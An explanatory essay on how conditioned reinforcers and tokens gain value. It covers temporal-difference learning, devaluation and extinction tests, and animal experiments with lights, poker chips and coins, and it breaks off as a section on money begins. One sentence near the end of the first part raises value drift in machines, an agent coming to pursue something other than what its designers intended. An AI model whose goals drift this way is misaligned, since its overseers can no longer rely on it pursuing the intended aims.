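# How conditioned reinforcers and acquired tastes become strong desires with little survival value

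## How learning gives value to things that do not help survival

A conditioned reinforcer strengthens behaviour only because the learner has linked it with another reinforcer. The click of a dog trainer's clicker, for example, is at first just a noise to a puppy. After the trainer has repeatedly followed the click with food, the click by itself is enough to teach the dog a new trick, even if the food comes late or is occasionally left out. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, a review of behavioural methods in animal care, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner showed in the laboratory that a clicking sound that had earlier come with food could keep an animal pressing a lever when the pressing brought no food.

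A trainer's click neither feeds nor protects a dog. People also go to great effort for things that do neither, such as banknotes, postage stamps, the burn of spicy food, and difficult, unpaid hobbies. Ordinary learning seems able to produce such wants. It is less clear whether learning only makes the click stand in for food or can leave the dog wanting the click even when food no longer matters.

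### Reinforcers, means and ends

A reinforcer is an event that makes a behaviour more frequent when it follows that behaviour. A primary reinforcer does this without prior learning, as food does for a hungry animal. A conditioned (or secondary) reinforcer does it only after learning. A sweet taste is rewarding the first time an animal encounters it, but the animal has to learn what food looks like, so *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* classifies even the sight of food as a conditioned reinforcer.

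A generalised reinforcer is a conditioned reinforcer that the learner has linked with many different rewards. Money is the standard example, and Skinner added praise and high grades at school. He conjectured that the links add up, so that a signal for both food and water should attract an animal more than a signal for food alone. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people and animals acquire their incentives, Rigoli (2026) judges the experimental support for this modest at best. Rigoli suggests that the number of settings matters more than the number of rewards, though nobody has tested this systematically either. For example, money that buys goods in many town markets would become more valuable in itself than money accepted in only one.

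An acquired taste is a learned liking for a flavour or sensation that was at first neutral or unpleasant. People who have acquired a taste for coffee report that the coffee itself has come to taste good, whereas a dog that works for a click need not enjoy the sound.

These definitions rest on the old distinction between means and ends. People want a means for what it leads to, and an end for its own sake. Rigoli makes the distinction exact with a reward function, which assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. An end has a nonzero value. In Rigoli's example, a chocolate bar has the value 10 and the fridge that holds it has the value 0. The fridge is useful to someone who wants chocolate, but its usefulness comes from a belief about what is inside, and its value in the reward function stays at 0. Some things are both means and ends, such as running for a person who enjoys it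 and also runs to stay healthy. Watching someone open a fridge or go for a run will usually not show whether the action is a means, an end, or both.

How much a person wants something can also differ from how much they like it. Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that brain systems using the chemical dopamine produce "wanting" for drugs and other rewards, while the pleasure of consuming them has another source. On their account, drugs make those systems lastingly oversensitive in some vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without liking it more. The quotation marks distinguish this urge, which a cue sets off, from an ordinary desire for a goal that a person could put into words. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes the strength of the urge as depending on the cue's history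 with reward and on the state of the dopamine system at that moment.

In an extreme case, described in *Wanting what hurts*, researchers stimulated neurons in rats' amygdala, a region deep in the brain, and this attracted the rats to something that harmed them. The researchers present this as a laboratory model of addiction, but caution that no person has become addicted through such stimulation. The experiment shows that intense attraction can exist without enjoyment. Lever presses therefore measure only wanting, and a claim that an animal or person has come to like something needs separate evidence.

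### Three senses of "reward"

The word "reward" can mean a benefit to survival or reproduction, such as the calories in a meal. It can also mean the reward signal, the quantity in a brain or a training program that drives learning from outcomes. In everyday speech, it often just means getting what one wants. These usually occur together, as when a hungry animal finds food, so the meanings are easy to confuse.

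An artificial sweetener tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, so it can drive learning without nourishing anyone. Rigoli classes addictive drugs as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in virtually everybody, but these drugs also harm the body. A stamp collector who finds a missing stamp gets what they want. Whether the find also produces a primary reward, such as the pleasure of novelty or other people's admiration, depends on the collector.

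Evolution gave animals reward signals that, on average, accompanied survival and reproduction in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Learning depends on these signals, not on the benefit itself, so desires with little survival value are not very surprising. In a training program, the mismatch has a different origin. The program has no survival to promote, and its designers choose a reward signal that may or may not match what they hoped to get.

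### How value spreads

The most widely used account of how a neutral thing gains value is the temporal-difference rule. Computer scientists use it to train programs, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model animals. The learner keeps a learned value V for each situation, an estimate of how much reward will follow. When one situation gives way to the next, the learner compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect:

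prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(next) is the learned value of the new situation and V(now) that of the situation just left. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × prediction error

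Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and a light comes on just before food worth 1. Nothing follows the food, so V(next) is 0. At the first pairing the light has no value, so the error is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. At the second pairing the light already predicts half the food's value, so the error is 0.5 and the light's value rises to 0.75. A third pairing raises it to 0.875, and further pairings would bring it closer to 1.

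Now the experimenter disconnects the food and gives the animal a lever that only turns on the light. The situation in front of the lever starts with a value of 0. The first press brings no reward, so r is 0, but it leads to a light worth 0.875. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79. In a learner that strengthens whatever action came before a positive error, pressing becomes more likely, although it has never produced food. In the arithmetic, an error from a valued light is no different from an error from food.

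Psychologists test whether a signal has become a conditioned reinforcer. In the version of the test that *The amygdala* describes, an animal chooses between a lever that produces the signal and one that does nothing. A preference for the first lever shows that the signal has become reinforcing.

Dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like the error term in the rule. *PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) summarises recordings in which the neurons first fire in a burst when the reward arrives, then over training come to fire at the signal instead. If the reward fails to come, their firing drops below its resting rate. But some versions of the rule also imply that the burst should move gradually backwards in time from the reward to the signal, and O'Reilly and colleagues find no strong evidence that it does.

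The rule also limits what can acquire value. Suppose the light already has a value of 1, and the experimenter starts sounding a tone with it before the same food. If the learner adds up the values of everything present, it already expects the food in full, so the error is 0 and the tone gains no value. Psychologists call this blocking. Rabbits that have learned that a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye learn little or nothing about a light that later accompanies the tone. So a stimulus paired with reward gains value only if it helps predict something the learner did not already expect.

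### Why borrowed value should fade

The light loses its value through the same calculation that gave it value. When the light comes on after that first press and no food follows, the error is 0 − 0.875, so the light's value drops by half of 0.875, to about 0.44. If the animal keeps pressing, the calculations continue as follows.

| Press | Light's value as it comes on | Prediction error at the press | Value of the lever situation afterwards |
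|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | +0.79 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

One press strengthens the habit, the next leaves it unchanged, and each press after that weakens it. The light's value falls without food at any learning rate, but a rate of 0.5 is high and makes the fall look more sudden than it would be in most learners. With α at 0.1, the light would have to come on about seven times without food before its value halved.

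This weakening of learned behaviour when the expected reward no longer comes is called extinction, and it makes the lasting value of money, stamps and the rest puzzling. The temporal-difference rule explains well how value passes from food to a light, or from a light to a lever, but it also implies that this learned value fades once the original reward stops. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who first studied this kind of learning, saw both effects. His assistant taught a dog that the sound of a metronome meant food, then repeatedly showed it a black square followed by the metronome and no food. After ten showings the dog salivated at the square. But each showing also taught the dog that the metronome no longer meant food, which is why experimenters find it hard to build longer chains of signals unless they include some trials with food.

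If strong desires for useless things do last, something must maintain them. The simplest possibility is an occasional reward. If food follows the light half the time, the light's value hovers around 0.5 for as long as that continues, and an observer who saw only the times when no food came would think the animal was working without reward.

Another possibility is that brains do not follow the temporal-difference rule exactly. O'Reilly and colleagues propose an alternative with two systems. The primary-value system is always learning to expect the reward itself. The learned-value system attaches value to signals, but it learns only when a primary reward is present or the primary-value system expects one. A signal therefore does not lose value just because there is no food when it appears. The model also handles irregular delays. Their example is a dog that gets excited at the jingle of its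 leash, although its owner may still go to the bathroom, turn off the television and check email before the walk.

In the equations of O'Reilly and colleagues, a signal can also keep some value after food stops following it. The signal loses value at first because the animal still expects the food. But the expectation fades too, and once it falls below a threshold, the learned-value system stops updating and the signal keeps whatever value it has left. The amount depends on how fast each system learns. This result comes from the model, not from measurements of animals. The model also implies that value should hardly pass beyond the second link of a chain, while the temporal-difference rule sets no such limit. The evidence on this point favours the model, since the only two studies of longer chains that the researchers could find reported weak effects or none.

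Extinction may also suppress a learned value without erasing it. Animals that have stopped responding to a signal in one chamber often start again in a different chamber, or after some time. Those experiments measured reactions such as salivation, and Rigoli points out that nobody has established whether an animal's willingness to work for something returns in the same way.

### Stored values and planning

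A learner that follows the temporal-difference rule stores a number for the light, 0.875 in the example, that contains no information about food. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching, which means storing a single number for the long-run worth of a situation, separate from the outcomes that produced it. Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe such values as "free-floating".

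Suppose the animal eats the food in another room, with no light or lever in sight, becomes ill, and no longer wants the food. Making the original reward unwanted in this way is called devaluation. The light's stored value is still 0.875, because the rule changes the value of a situation only when the animal passes through it, and the animal has not seen the light since. If the animal is put back with the lever, it should press for the light just as before.

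A learner that plans instead keeps a model of what leads to what (the lever turns on the light, the light comes before food) and separately stores how good the food is. It uses both to work out the value of pressing each time it has to choose. Before the illness, pressing is worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. If the illness changes the food's value from 1 to −1, pressing is worth −0.9 at the next choice, and the animal stops pressing without having to try the lever again. But the planner has to know that the food is now worth less, and sometimes it has to eat the food to find out. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which rats that had eaten a food only when hungry kept pressing for it at the same rate when full, until they had eaten some on a full stomach.

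Real animals appear to both plan ahead and rely on stored values. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain runs the two systems side by side and acts on whichever is more certain at the time. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should guide behaviour early in training. But each step of looking ahead takes effort and adds error, so stored values tend to take over in simple, well-practised tasks. If that is right, long, repetitive practice makes a desire less dependent on its outcome. For simplicity, the model treats the two systems as strictly separate.

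Rigoli draws a stronger conclusion. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) reported in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* that rats will work for a food signal even after illness has put them off the food. Rigoli takes this as proof that the signal has entered the reward function and become an end. On this view, learning first gives the signal a stored value, and the planner then includes that value in its list of what is good in itself. The evidence does not seem to require this second step. In the worked example, a learner with no planner and no list of ends presses the lever for the light, and would do so whatever had happened to the food in the meantime. Rigoli may still be right, especially about people, who make elaborate plans to get money or stamps. But showing this would require a case in which the learner plans towards the signal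 and keeps doing so after the signal has had every chance to lose its stored value.

Devaluation and extinction are therefore different tests, and a desire can pass one and fail the other.

| What supports the desire | After devaluation elsewhere | When the reward stops coming |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in which the thing is a means | Drops as soon as the learner knows the outcome is bad | Drops once the learner sees that the thing leads nowhere |
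| A stored value | Stays the same at first | Fades with each unrewarded encounter |
| The thing itself, as an end | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Experimenters usually devalue the food and then test the animal with no food on offer. Daw and colleagues explain that if pressing still produced the spoiled food, the animal would learn about it directly during the test, and even a learner that relied only on stored values would soon stop pressing. But extinction begins with the first unrewarded press, so the early part of the test gives the best measure of the effect of devaluation.

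Devaluation and extinction tests are both hard to run outside the laboratory. A generalised reinforcer such as money leads to many rewards, and a devaluation test would have to spoil all of them. Illness may put a person off one food, but their money still buys all the others. An extinction test requires that the reward has stopped, but human pursuits tend to gain new rewards over time. A person who took up a hobby to please a parent may now have friends who share it. When such a desire lasts for decades, it may look like a desire for the thing itself, even though a different reward has replaced the original one.

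### What to ask of a particular desire

Classifying a desire requires knowing what the learner associated its object with, which could be food, approval, novelty or relief. As an example of relief, Rigoli cites experiments in which animals preferred options that brought a signal that no shock was coming. Classifying the desire also requires knowing whether it persists after devaluation and extinction, though both tests have limits. Gordon Allport, an American personality psychologist, thought that many adult motives outlive their origins, which he called functional autonomy.

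A desire that is useless for survival may take almost none of a person's time, money or health, or it may take what they need for other things they care about. Even a desire that takes a lot may have arisen in the usual way.

An animal that presses a lever for a light is learning normally. It applies a sound rule to the experience it has had, and the experimenter then changes the conditions. In Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction, by contrast, the drug alters the mechanism of wanting itself, so it is natural to say that something has gone wrong. The difference also matters for value drift in machines, which is a change during training or use in what an agent pursues, away from what was intended. Such drift might come from a faulty learning process or from one that works as designed.

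## Signals and tokens that animals work for

A rat will learn to press a lever that only turns on a light, provided the light used to come before food. Chimpanzees will lift a heavy handle for a poker chip, and some do so even when they cannot spend the chip until the next day. Neither the light nor the chip does the animal any good in itself. Psychologists can run tests on animals that would be impractical with people. They can spoil the food, stop supplying it, or damage one part of the brain, and see whether the animal keeps working.

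### Working for a signal alone

Psychologists call the two-lever test for a conditioned reinforcer the acquisition of a new response, or the new-response test. The animal gets the levers only after days or weeks of the signal being paired with food, and by then the food has stopped. In some versions, the second lever turns on a signal that was never paired with food. Presses on that lever show how much the animal would press out of restlessness or because it likes any change in its surroundings.

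Suppose a rat had always pressed a lever for food and heard a click each time. If it kept pressing when only the click followed, the click might only be making the situation look like the old one, so that the rat was slow to notice that the food had stopped. Testing the click with a new response, such as pressing a lever that has never produced food, rules this out.

Rats reliably work for a signal that has come before food. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports an experiment with more than 1,500 rats in which the signal was a lever that appeared before food. The rats later learned to poke their noses into a hole that did nothing but make the lever appear. The effect was very clear overall, but some rats worked much harder than others. During the earlier training, some had gone to the lever when it appeared, which researchers call sign-tracking, while others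 had gone to where the food would arrive. The sign-trackers later worked harder to make the lever appear. Animals with much the same training can therefore differ in how strongly they desire the signal.

An animal can expect food after a signal without being willing to work for the signal. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, played 22 rats a neutral sound, A, followed by another neutral sound, B, twelve times. They then began giving the rats sugar pellets after B. The rats had never had food after A, but they connected the two pairings and went to the food tray when A sounded. Yet they pressed a lever that produced A no more than one that produced a control sound, although they did press for B.

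The researchers reversed the order for 15 other rats, which heard A before B only after learning that B meant food. These rats pressed for A about as much as for B. Both groups had heard A before B equally often, and neither had ever received food straight after A. The groups differed in whether B already signaled food when they heard A before it.

The temporal-difference rule predicts this. While B's stored value is 0, pairing A with B produces no prediction error, so A gains no value. A rat that was planning its way to food would have had a reason to press for A whichever pairing came first, since A led to B and B led to food. The result therefore suggests that pressing in the new-response test comes mostly from a stored value rather than a plan to get food.

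### When the food has made the rat ill

If rats work for a signal because of its stored value, spoiling the food should make no difference at first. Parkinson and colleagues found that their rats still worked for the signal after the food was spoiled. Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) knew of no other test when they ran their own version two years later, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*.

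Burke and colleagues gave hungry rats sugar pellets flavoured with banana, chocolate or grape. A light or a sound came on for 30 seconds, and three pellets of one flavour dropped into a food cup. After two to three weeks of this training, some of the rats were given the same pellets in their home cages for ten minutes, then immediately injected with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other rats had the same injections but ate their pellets on different days, so they had no reason to connect the food with the illness. After two or three rounds, the rats that had become ill after eating stopped eating the pellets.

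All the rats then went back to the training chamber, which now had a lever and a chain but no food cup. For some rats, the lever turned on the food signal for one second and the chain turned on a control signal. For others, it was the other way round. On average, it took two presses or pulls to produce a signal. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food signal than for the control signal. Rats that now refused the pellets worked for the food signal about as much as rats that still ate them.

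This experiment used only eleven rats, and their preference for the food signal was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). With so few animals, the researchers could also have missed a fair-sized drop in effort caused by spoiling the food, so "no effect of devaluation" is a weaker finding than it sounds. It has some support, because twelve more undamaged rats in another part of the study behaved the same way, as did the rats that Parkinson and colleagues tested.

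The signal had a value of its own, in that the rats' effort did not depend on the food's current value to them. Burke and colleagues think such a signal triggers a general good feeling not tied to any particular food. But the rats had not encountered the signal since their illness, so the result fits a value stored before the illness just as well as it fits a desire for the signal as an end in itself.

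### A signal that calls a flavour to mind

Burke and colleagues also wanted to know whether a signal could attract a rat just by reminding it of a particular food. They needed a signal that the rat had linked with a flavour but not with the general pleasure of eating. They made one using a variant of blocking, the effect in which an animal learns nothing about a signal if it already expects everything that follows the signal.

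The method needs two foods that rats like equally well but can tell apart. When Burke and colleagues offered hungry rats banana pellets beside grape or chocolate ones, the rats ate about as much of each. After eating freely from one flavour for 20 minutes, they preferred the other, showing they could tell the two apart.

Suppose a rat has learned that a large light means banana and a small light means grape. The experimenters play a tone with the large light, and banana pellets arrive as usual. The rat already expected them, so it learns nothing about the tone. The experimenters also play a hissing noise with the small light, but deliver banana instead of grape. The food is as good as the rat expected and only the flavour is a surprise, so the noise should come to mean banana without gaining any of the general good feeling.

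| Signal | What the rat expected | What arrived | What the rat can learn about the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large light, by itself at the start of training | Nothing | Banana | Something good is coming, and it is banana |
| Tone, together with the large light | Banana | Banana | Nothing |
| Noise, together with the small light | Grape | Banana | The flavour will be banana |

Five rats received this training. In the new-response test, they worked harder for the noise than for the tone, and about as hard for the noise as for the large light.

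The rat worked for a signal that carried a flavour and no good feeling because the noise reminded it of banana pellets, which it still liked. On this reading, the noise has no value of its own and gets its value from the food each time, so spoiling the food should destroy that value. Burke and colleagues report that in a companion study, devaluing the food completely abolished work for a signal of this kind. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, had a similarly selective effect in that study, since the damaged rats worked normally for an ordinary food signal but not for the flavour signal.

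The rats in the devaluation experiment became ill in their home cages, so they might not have connected the illness with pellets in the training chamber. The companion study makes this less likely if it spoiled the food in the same way, because its rats stopped working for the flavour signal and so evidently did make the connection.

An ordinary signal should attract a rat through both its stored value and the food it calls to mind. After the food was devalued, the reminder should no longer have helped, yet the rats did not work measurably less for the ordinary signal. Perhaps the stored value alone is enough to produce all the work, or perhaps the drop was too small to detect in eleven rats.

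The result with the flavour signal is harder to reconcile with Sharpe and colleagues' finding that rats expected food after A but would not work for A. If being reminded of food is enough, the rats should have pressed at least a few times for A. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that animals may work for a signal only if it has come directly before something that was valuable at the time. Real pellets had followed the noise, but A had only ever come before another neutral sound.

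In a further experiment, Burke and colleagues used a toxin to destroy more than three quarters of the basolateral amygdala in twelve rats before training. Previous studies had linked this part of the brain to learning about rewards. The rats learned normally that the signal meant food, and they stopped eating pellets that had made them ill. But they did not work harder for the food signal than for the control signal on any day of the test, whereas twelve rats given harmless injections did. As with sound A, the rats expected food from the signal but did not want the signal itself.

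The damage was not very precise, and in most of the rats it also reached the neighbouring central nucleus. Other researchers have found that damage to the basolateral amygdala disrupts work for signals most when it occurs before the learning. Burke and colleagues therefore suspect that rats need the region more to attach value to signals than to act on that value later.

### Signposts or reinforcers

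These rats worked without food for only two or three half-hour sessions, and the signal came on for only a second or two at a time. In the amygdala experiment, the undamaged rats' preference for the food signal even grew over the three days, probably because they were still learning what the lever and the chain did. With more time, extinction would set in, so the new-response test gradually reduces the value it measures.

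Experimenters who want to study a signal for months therefore keep providing food, which makes the results harder to interpret. The signal may strengthen the action that produces it, as food does, or it may only show the animal where and when to find food. An animal that used the signal only to find food would still choose the action that produces it. But a second signal giving the same information would not make that action more attractive, and the animal would have no use for either signal once the food was gone.

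Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, found that animals choose between signals much as they choose between sources of food. Their pigeons could peck either of two keys to turn on a light that showed when food was available. The researchers varied how often each key produced the light but kept the rate of food the same. The birds divided their pecks roughly in proportion to how often each key produced the light, as they do with food.

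Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, had four pigeons peck at three lights in sequence for food. In phases where the middle light showed for certain whether food would come, the birds pecked faster at the first light than in other phases, although their overall chance of food was the same. Three of the four pecked faster at the first light than at the last, which came much closer to the food. Bell and Williams conclude that the middle light was a strong reinforcer, and that no theory based only on the time left until food can explain the result.

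However, it is not obvious why the middle light should have helped, since half of the news it gave was bad. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* raises this as a general difficulty: if a signal for food becomes attractive because of what follows it, a signal for no food should become unattractive for the same reason, and the two effects might be expected to cancel. Either good news affects animals more than bad news does, or animals find it rewarding to learn what is coming, whatever it is.

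Other evidence suggests that extra signals do not always add value. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007) reviews experiments in which animals chose between two routes to food, one of which offered more conditioned reinforcers along the way. The animals did not prefer that route and, if anything, tended to prefer the other. According to the review, this is unsurprising because the extra signals neither brought food closer nor made it better.

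Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, measures strength differently, by how hard an action is to disrupt. If an experimenter feeds a pigeon beforehand, for example, it will keep pecking for longer at a key that has given food frequently than at one that has given it less often. If signals strengthened behaviour as food does, more frequent signals should also make it more persistent. In the research that Shahan reviews, they appear not to. Shahan concludes that it is plausible to treat the signals as signposts, or means to an end, and adds that food itself may not work by strengthening behaviour either.

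The choice experiments do not settle the matter, because an animal that wants food has good reason to prefer the key that more often shows when food is available. The persistence results are better evidence for the signpost account, but that account has trouble explaining why rats worked for a signal of devalued pellets that they would no longer eat. The rats may have responded to the signal without considering whether they still wanted the food, which is roughly what it means for a signal to have a stored value. If so, a signal could guide an animal's choices without making its behaviour harder to disrupt. Of these results, perhaps only the finding that animals work for information suggests that they want signals for their own sake, contrary to the signpost account.

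### Chimpanzees and poker chips

A token lasts, unlike a light in a test chamber that goes off after a second, so an animal can carry it around, pile it up with others or refuse to part with it. In the 1930s, the psychologist John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale University's primate laboratory to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them one grape per chip. *Payday for Primates*, a popular account of the work published in Natural History in 1947, reports that the chimpanzees found the chips less interesting than toys until they learned what the chips could buy.

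Wolfe also threw brass slugs, which fitted the machine but yielded nothing, on the floor among the white chips. At first the chimpanzees eagerly grabbed both. Within a few days they had stopped picking up the slugs, but they scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another. When Wolfe then gave them a machine with a weighted handle to lift, they worked as readily for chips as for grapes but would not work for slugs.

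The chimpanzees differed greatly in their willingness to work for chips they could not spend straight away. Velt worked hard as long as he could run to the vending machine with each chip, but stopped when he had to wait an hour. Moos and Bimba kept working for chips they could not spend until the next day. In one ten-minute session Moos earned 185 chips by lifting an 18-pound handle, and he brushed them to the floor without stopping to pick them up. He was less patient at the vending machine, which he grabbed and shook when a grape did not come at once.

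Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, regard this kind of saving as one sign that an animal is using tokens something like money. An animal that trades each token as soon as it gets it may just be showing a conditioned response. By that standard, Moos and Bimba came closer to using money than Velt did.

Wolfe's next test suggests that Moos piled up chips to get grapes rather than to hoard them. Wolfe had noticed that Moos and Bimba slowed down as their piles grew, so he gave Moos 30 chips before a session began. Moos lifted the handle only 13 times in ten minutes, whereas he almost always lifted it at least 100 times when he started with no chips. Repeating the test gave the same result. If Moos wanted grapes, he had less need of another chip when he already had 30, but a collector of chips might have been expected to keep going.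 The test does not quite prove that he wanted grapes, because an appetite for the chips themselves could also wear off as they pile up.

Wolfe's coloured chips are better evidence. A blue chip bought two grapes, a red one bought a drink of water, and a yellow one bought a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. Thirsty chimpanzees passed over the white and blue chips and picked red ones. One chimpanzee, Bula, was buying grapes with blue chips when the experimenter put a white rat next to her. She edged around it, fetched a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped onto the experimenter's back. An animal guided only by how many rewards each colour had brought in the past would hardly have switched chips so quickly. Bula seems to have known what a yellow chip was for, and to have wanted it only when she wanted to leave.

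Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite the work of Wolfe and another early token researcher, J. T. Cowles, as showing that chimpanzees respond similarly to tokens and to food. In the 1930s, Cowles used food tokens as rewards for learning new tasks. Testing extinction would take more than delays of an hour or a day. An experimenter would have to close the vending machine permanently, leave the handle working, and measure how long the chimpanzees kept collecting chips.

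In the 1950s, Roger Kelleher had chimpanzees work for poker chips, which they could exchange for food once they had collected a certain number. *Token reinforcement*, a presentation on animal and human research (Hackenberg, 2018), describes how he varied the number of responses needed to earn each chip while keeping the exchange requirement the same. The chimpanzees tended to pause for a long time when they had few chips and to work fast once they had nearly enough. The chips were partly a reward and partly a sign of how close the next meal was. The chimpanzees' pace suggests that the chips' role as a sign matters a great deal, as one would expect from the signpost account.

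Some writers at the time took the chimpanzees' use of chips as evidence of higher mental processes. Skinner thought conditioning could explain it, and in *Cumulative Record* he recalls training a rat to do much the same. Allen and Kupfer's *Token Reinforcement* describes later experiments in other laboratories, where rats pressed levers for marbles that they could exchange for food. These results do not show that chimpanzees do the task in the same way as rats, and Bula's trip to the door is hard to explain unless she knew something about what the chip would get her.

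### What pigeons and monkeys do with tokens

Pigeons cannot easily handle poker chips, so Timothy Hackenberg and his colleagues used small lights in the wall of the chamber. A bird earns lit lamps by pecking and can later exchange each one for a few seconds of food. In one experiment (Jackson and Hackenberg, 1996; abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club), pigeons chose between one lamp at once and three lamps after a delay. At first they generally took the single lamp, but that choice also affected how soon they could exchange it. When the experimenters made the wait for the exchange equal in most conditions, all the birds chose the three delayed lamps more often, so getting a token sooner mattered little to them if it did not bring food sooner.

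Pigeons also work hard for tokens when they cannot tell how many they will need. Hackenberg describes an experiment in which pigeons had to peck 50 times to earn each token. They pecked faster when the number of tokens needed for an exchange varied than when it was fixed at the same average. An unpredictable exchange, like food that only sometimes follows a light, can sustain a lot of work without immediate reward.

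Tokens that animals can exchange for more than one thing are closer to money. Skinner expected such generalised reinforcers to be useful because the animal's condition at any one moment would hardly matter. In a 2015 experiment by Tan and Hackenberg, pigeons chose between tokens for food, tokens for water and tokens that they could exchange for either. The birds had to get all their food and water this way. Hackenberg reports that the generalised tokens could substitute for the other kinds. A pigeon that has eaten enough may still be thirsty, so a generalised token stays worth having for longer, even if the pigeon has no special attachment to the token itself.

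Hackenberg concludes that individuals value tokens they have earned more than tokens they got for nothing, and mind losing them more. This is harder to explain by what the tokens can be exchanged for, since both kinds buy the same things. Something about how a token was acquired must add to its value, perhaps the effort or the fact that an earned token has also followed a successful action.

Monkeys sometimes favour one kind of token even when choosing another would get them more food. Beran and Parrish describe an experiment in which ten capuchin monkeys learned that they could exchange one type of token for three pieces of food and another type for one. They then chose between a single three-piece token and up to five one-piece tokens. Four monkeys took whichever option gave them more food. Another four kept choosing the three-piece token even when four or five one-piece tokens would have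 brought more food. The other two preferred the larger number of tokens even when it meant less food.

In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Addessi, Mancini and colleagues, 2008), five capuchins chose between different amounts of three foods, and later between tokens for the same foods. They ranked the tokens in the same order as the foods, but showed stronger preferences between tokens. In 13 of 25 token sessions, a monkey always chose one type of token over another, regardless of how many of each were offered. One monkey always took a single token for a Cheerio over as many as six tokens for sunflower seeds.

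Addessi and colleagues suggest that the monkeys focused on the token itself and overlooked how many there were. The monkeys also had to hand over their tokens one at a time, which took a few seconds each and may have made a larger number less attractive. If the first explanation is right, the better token had become attractive as a kind of object, beyond what it could be exchanged for on that occasion. This would be a small example of a means attracting more effort than its end justifies, but the monkeys' preference could equally come from difficulty multiplying value by number.

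A capuchin called Trader, also described in Natural History, is the best candidate for an animal that liked exchange itself. He first offered zoo visitors bits of wood and straw for peanuts. A psychologist then taught him that chips of different colours bought different foods. After a large meal of his favourite food, Trader still offered chips, and he seemed to pick yellow ones, which bought nothing. He sometimes offered green ones too, although they bought bread, which he would not eat. The magazine's explanation was that he enjoyed making a deal.

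Trader kept trading even when he was full and, at least for the moment, didn't want food. But he was only one monkey, and he may have wanted the attention of the psychologist who sat in front of him and held out a hand. When the psychologist accepted several offerings in a row and gave him nothing in return, Trader screamed and beat the floor with his heels.

### Coins that raccoons and pigs would not give up

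Keller and Marian Breland, American animal trainers who had worked with Skinner, prepared animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described trying to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box in return for food. The raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it.

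When the Brelands then required two coins for each piece of food, the trouble became much worse. The raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. It did this more and more, even though it got no food for it, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

Their pigs had a similar problem. A pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away and usually had to deposit four or five of them for one reward. At first it did this quickly, but over weeks or months it slowed down because it kept dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout, and tossing it in the air. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, but making it hungrier did not help. In the end it took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and was not getting enough to eat. The same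 thing happened with one pig after another.

The coins had come before food many times, so their learned value probably helps explain why the raccoon clutched them. But it does not explain how the animals handled the coins. Raccoons rub and dip food with their paws, pigs dig for food with their snouts, and each animal treated the coin as its species treats food. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", in which learned behaviour gradually gives way to inborn behaviour, even when the inborn behaviour delays the reward.

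Sign-tracking, which researchers studied in detail only later, suggests how the two fit together. Many animals approach and handle a signal for food as if it were food. Rubbing is part of how raccoons eat, and learning determines which object they rub, so the raccoon rubs coins and not pebbles. More training strengthens the link between coin and food and so increases the rubbing, which fits the fact that it got worse over weeks.

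In an experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, rats took longer to move tokens when the reward was food than when it was water. Making them hungrier or thirstier did not change their speed, although it should have if they had held on to tokens because of how much they wanted the reward. The difference between food and water fits the idea that the delay came from treating the token like food, though the experiment is only a partial test of it. The rats also moved nylon tokens more slowly than metal ones.

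Wolfe's chimpanzees, by contrast, readily gave up their chips whenever the vending machine was open, though they had at least as much reason to value them. So a strong learned value does not by itself make an animal hold on to a token. The Brelands also did not show that their animals wanted coins the way Moos wanted chips. To find out, an experimenter would have to give a pig a new action that produced only another coin, and see whether the pig still worked for coins after the food had made it ill.

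## Money

Money is a token that most adults spend a large part of their lives earning. It has existed for only about 3,000 years, or roughly 120 generations, which Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, consider too short a time for humans to have evolved an instinct for it. People who grow up in a society without money also take to it quickly when they move to one that has it, so they must be able to learn the desire within a lifetime.

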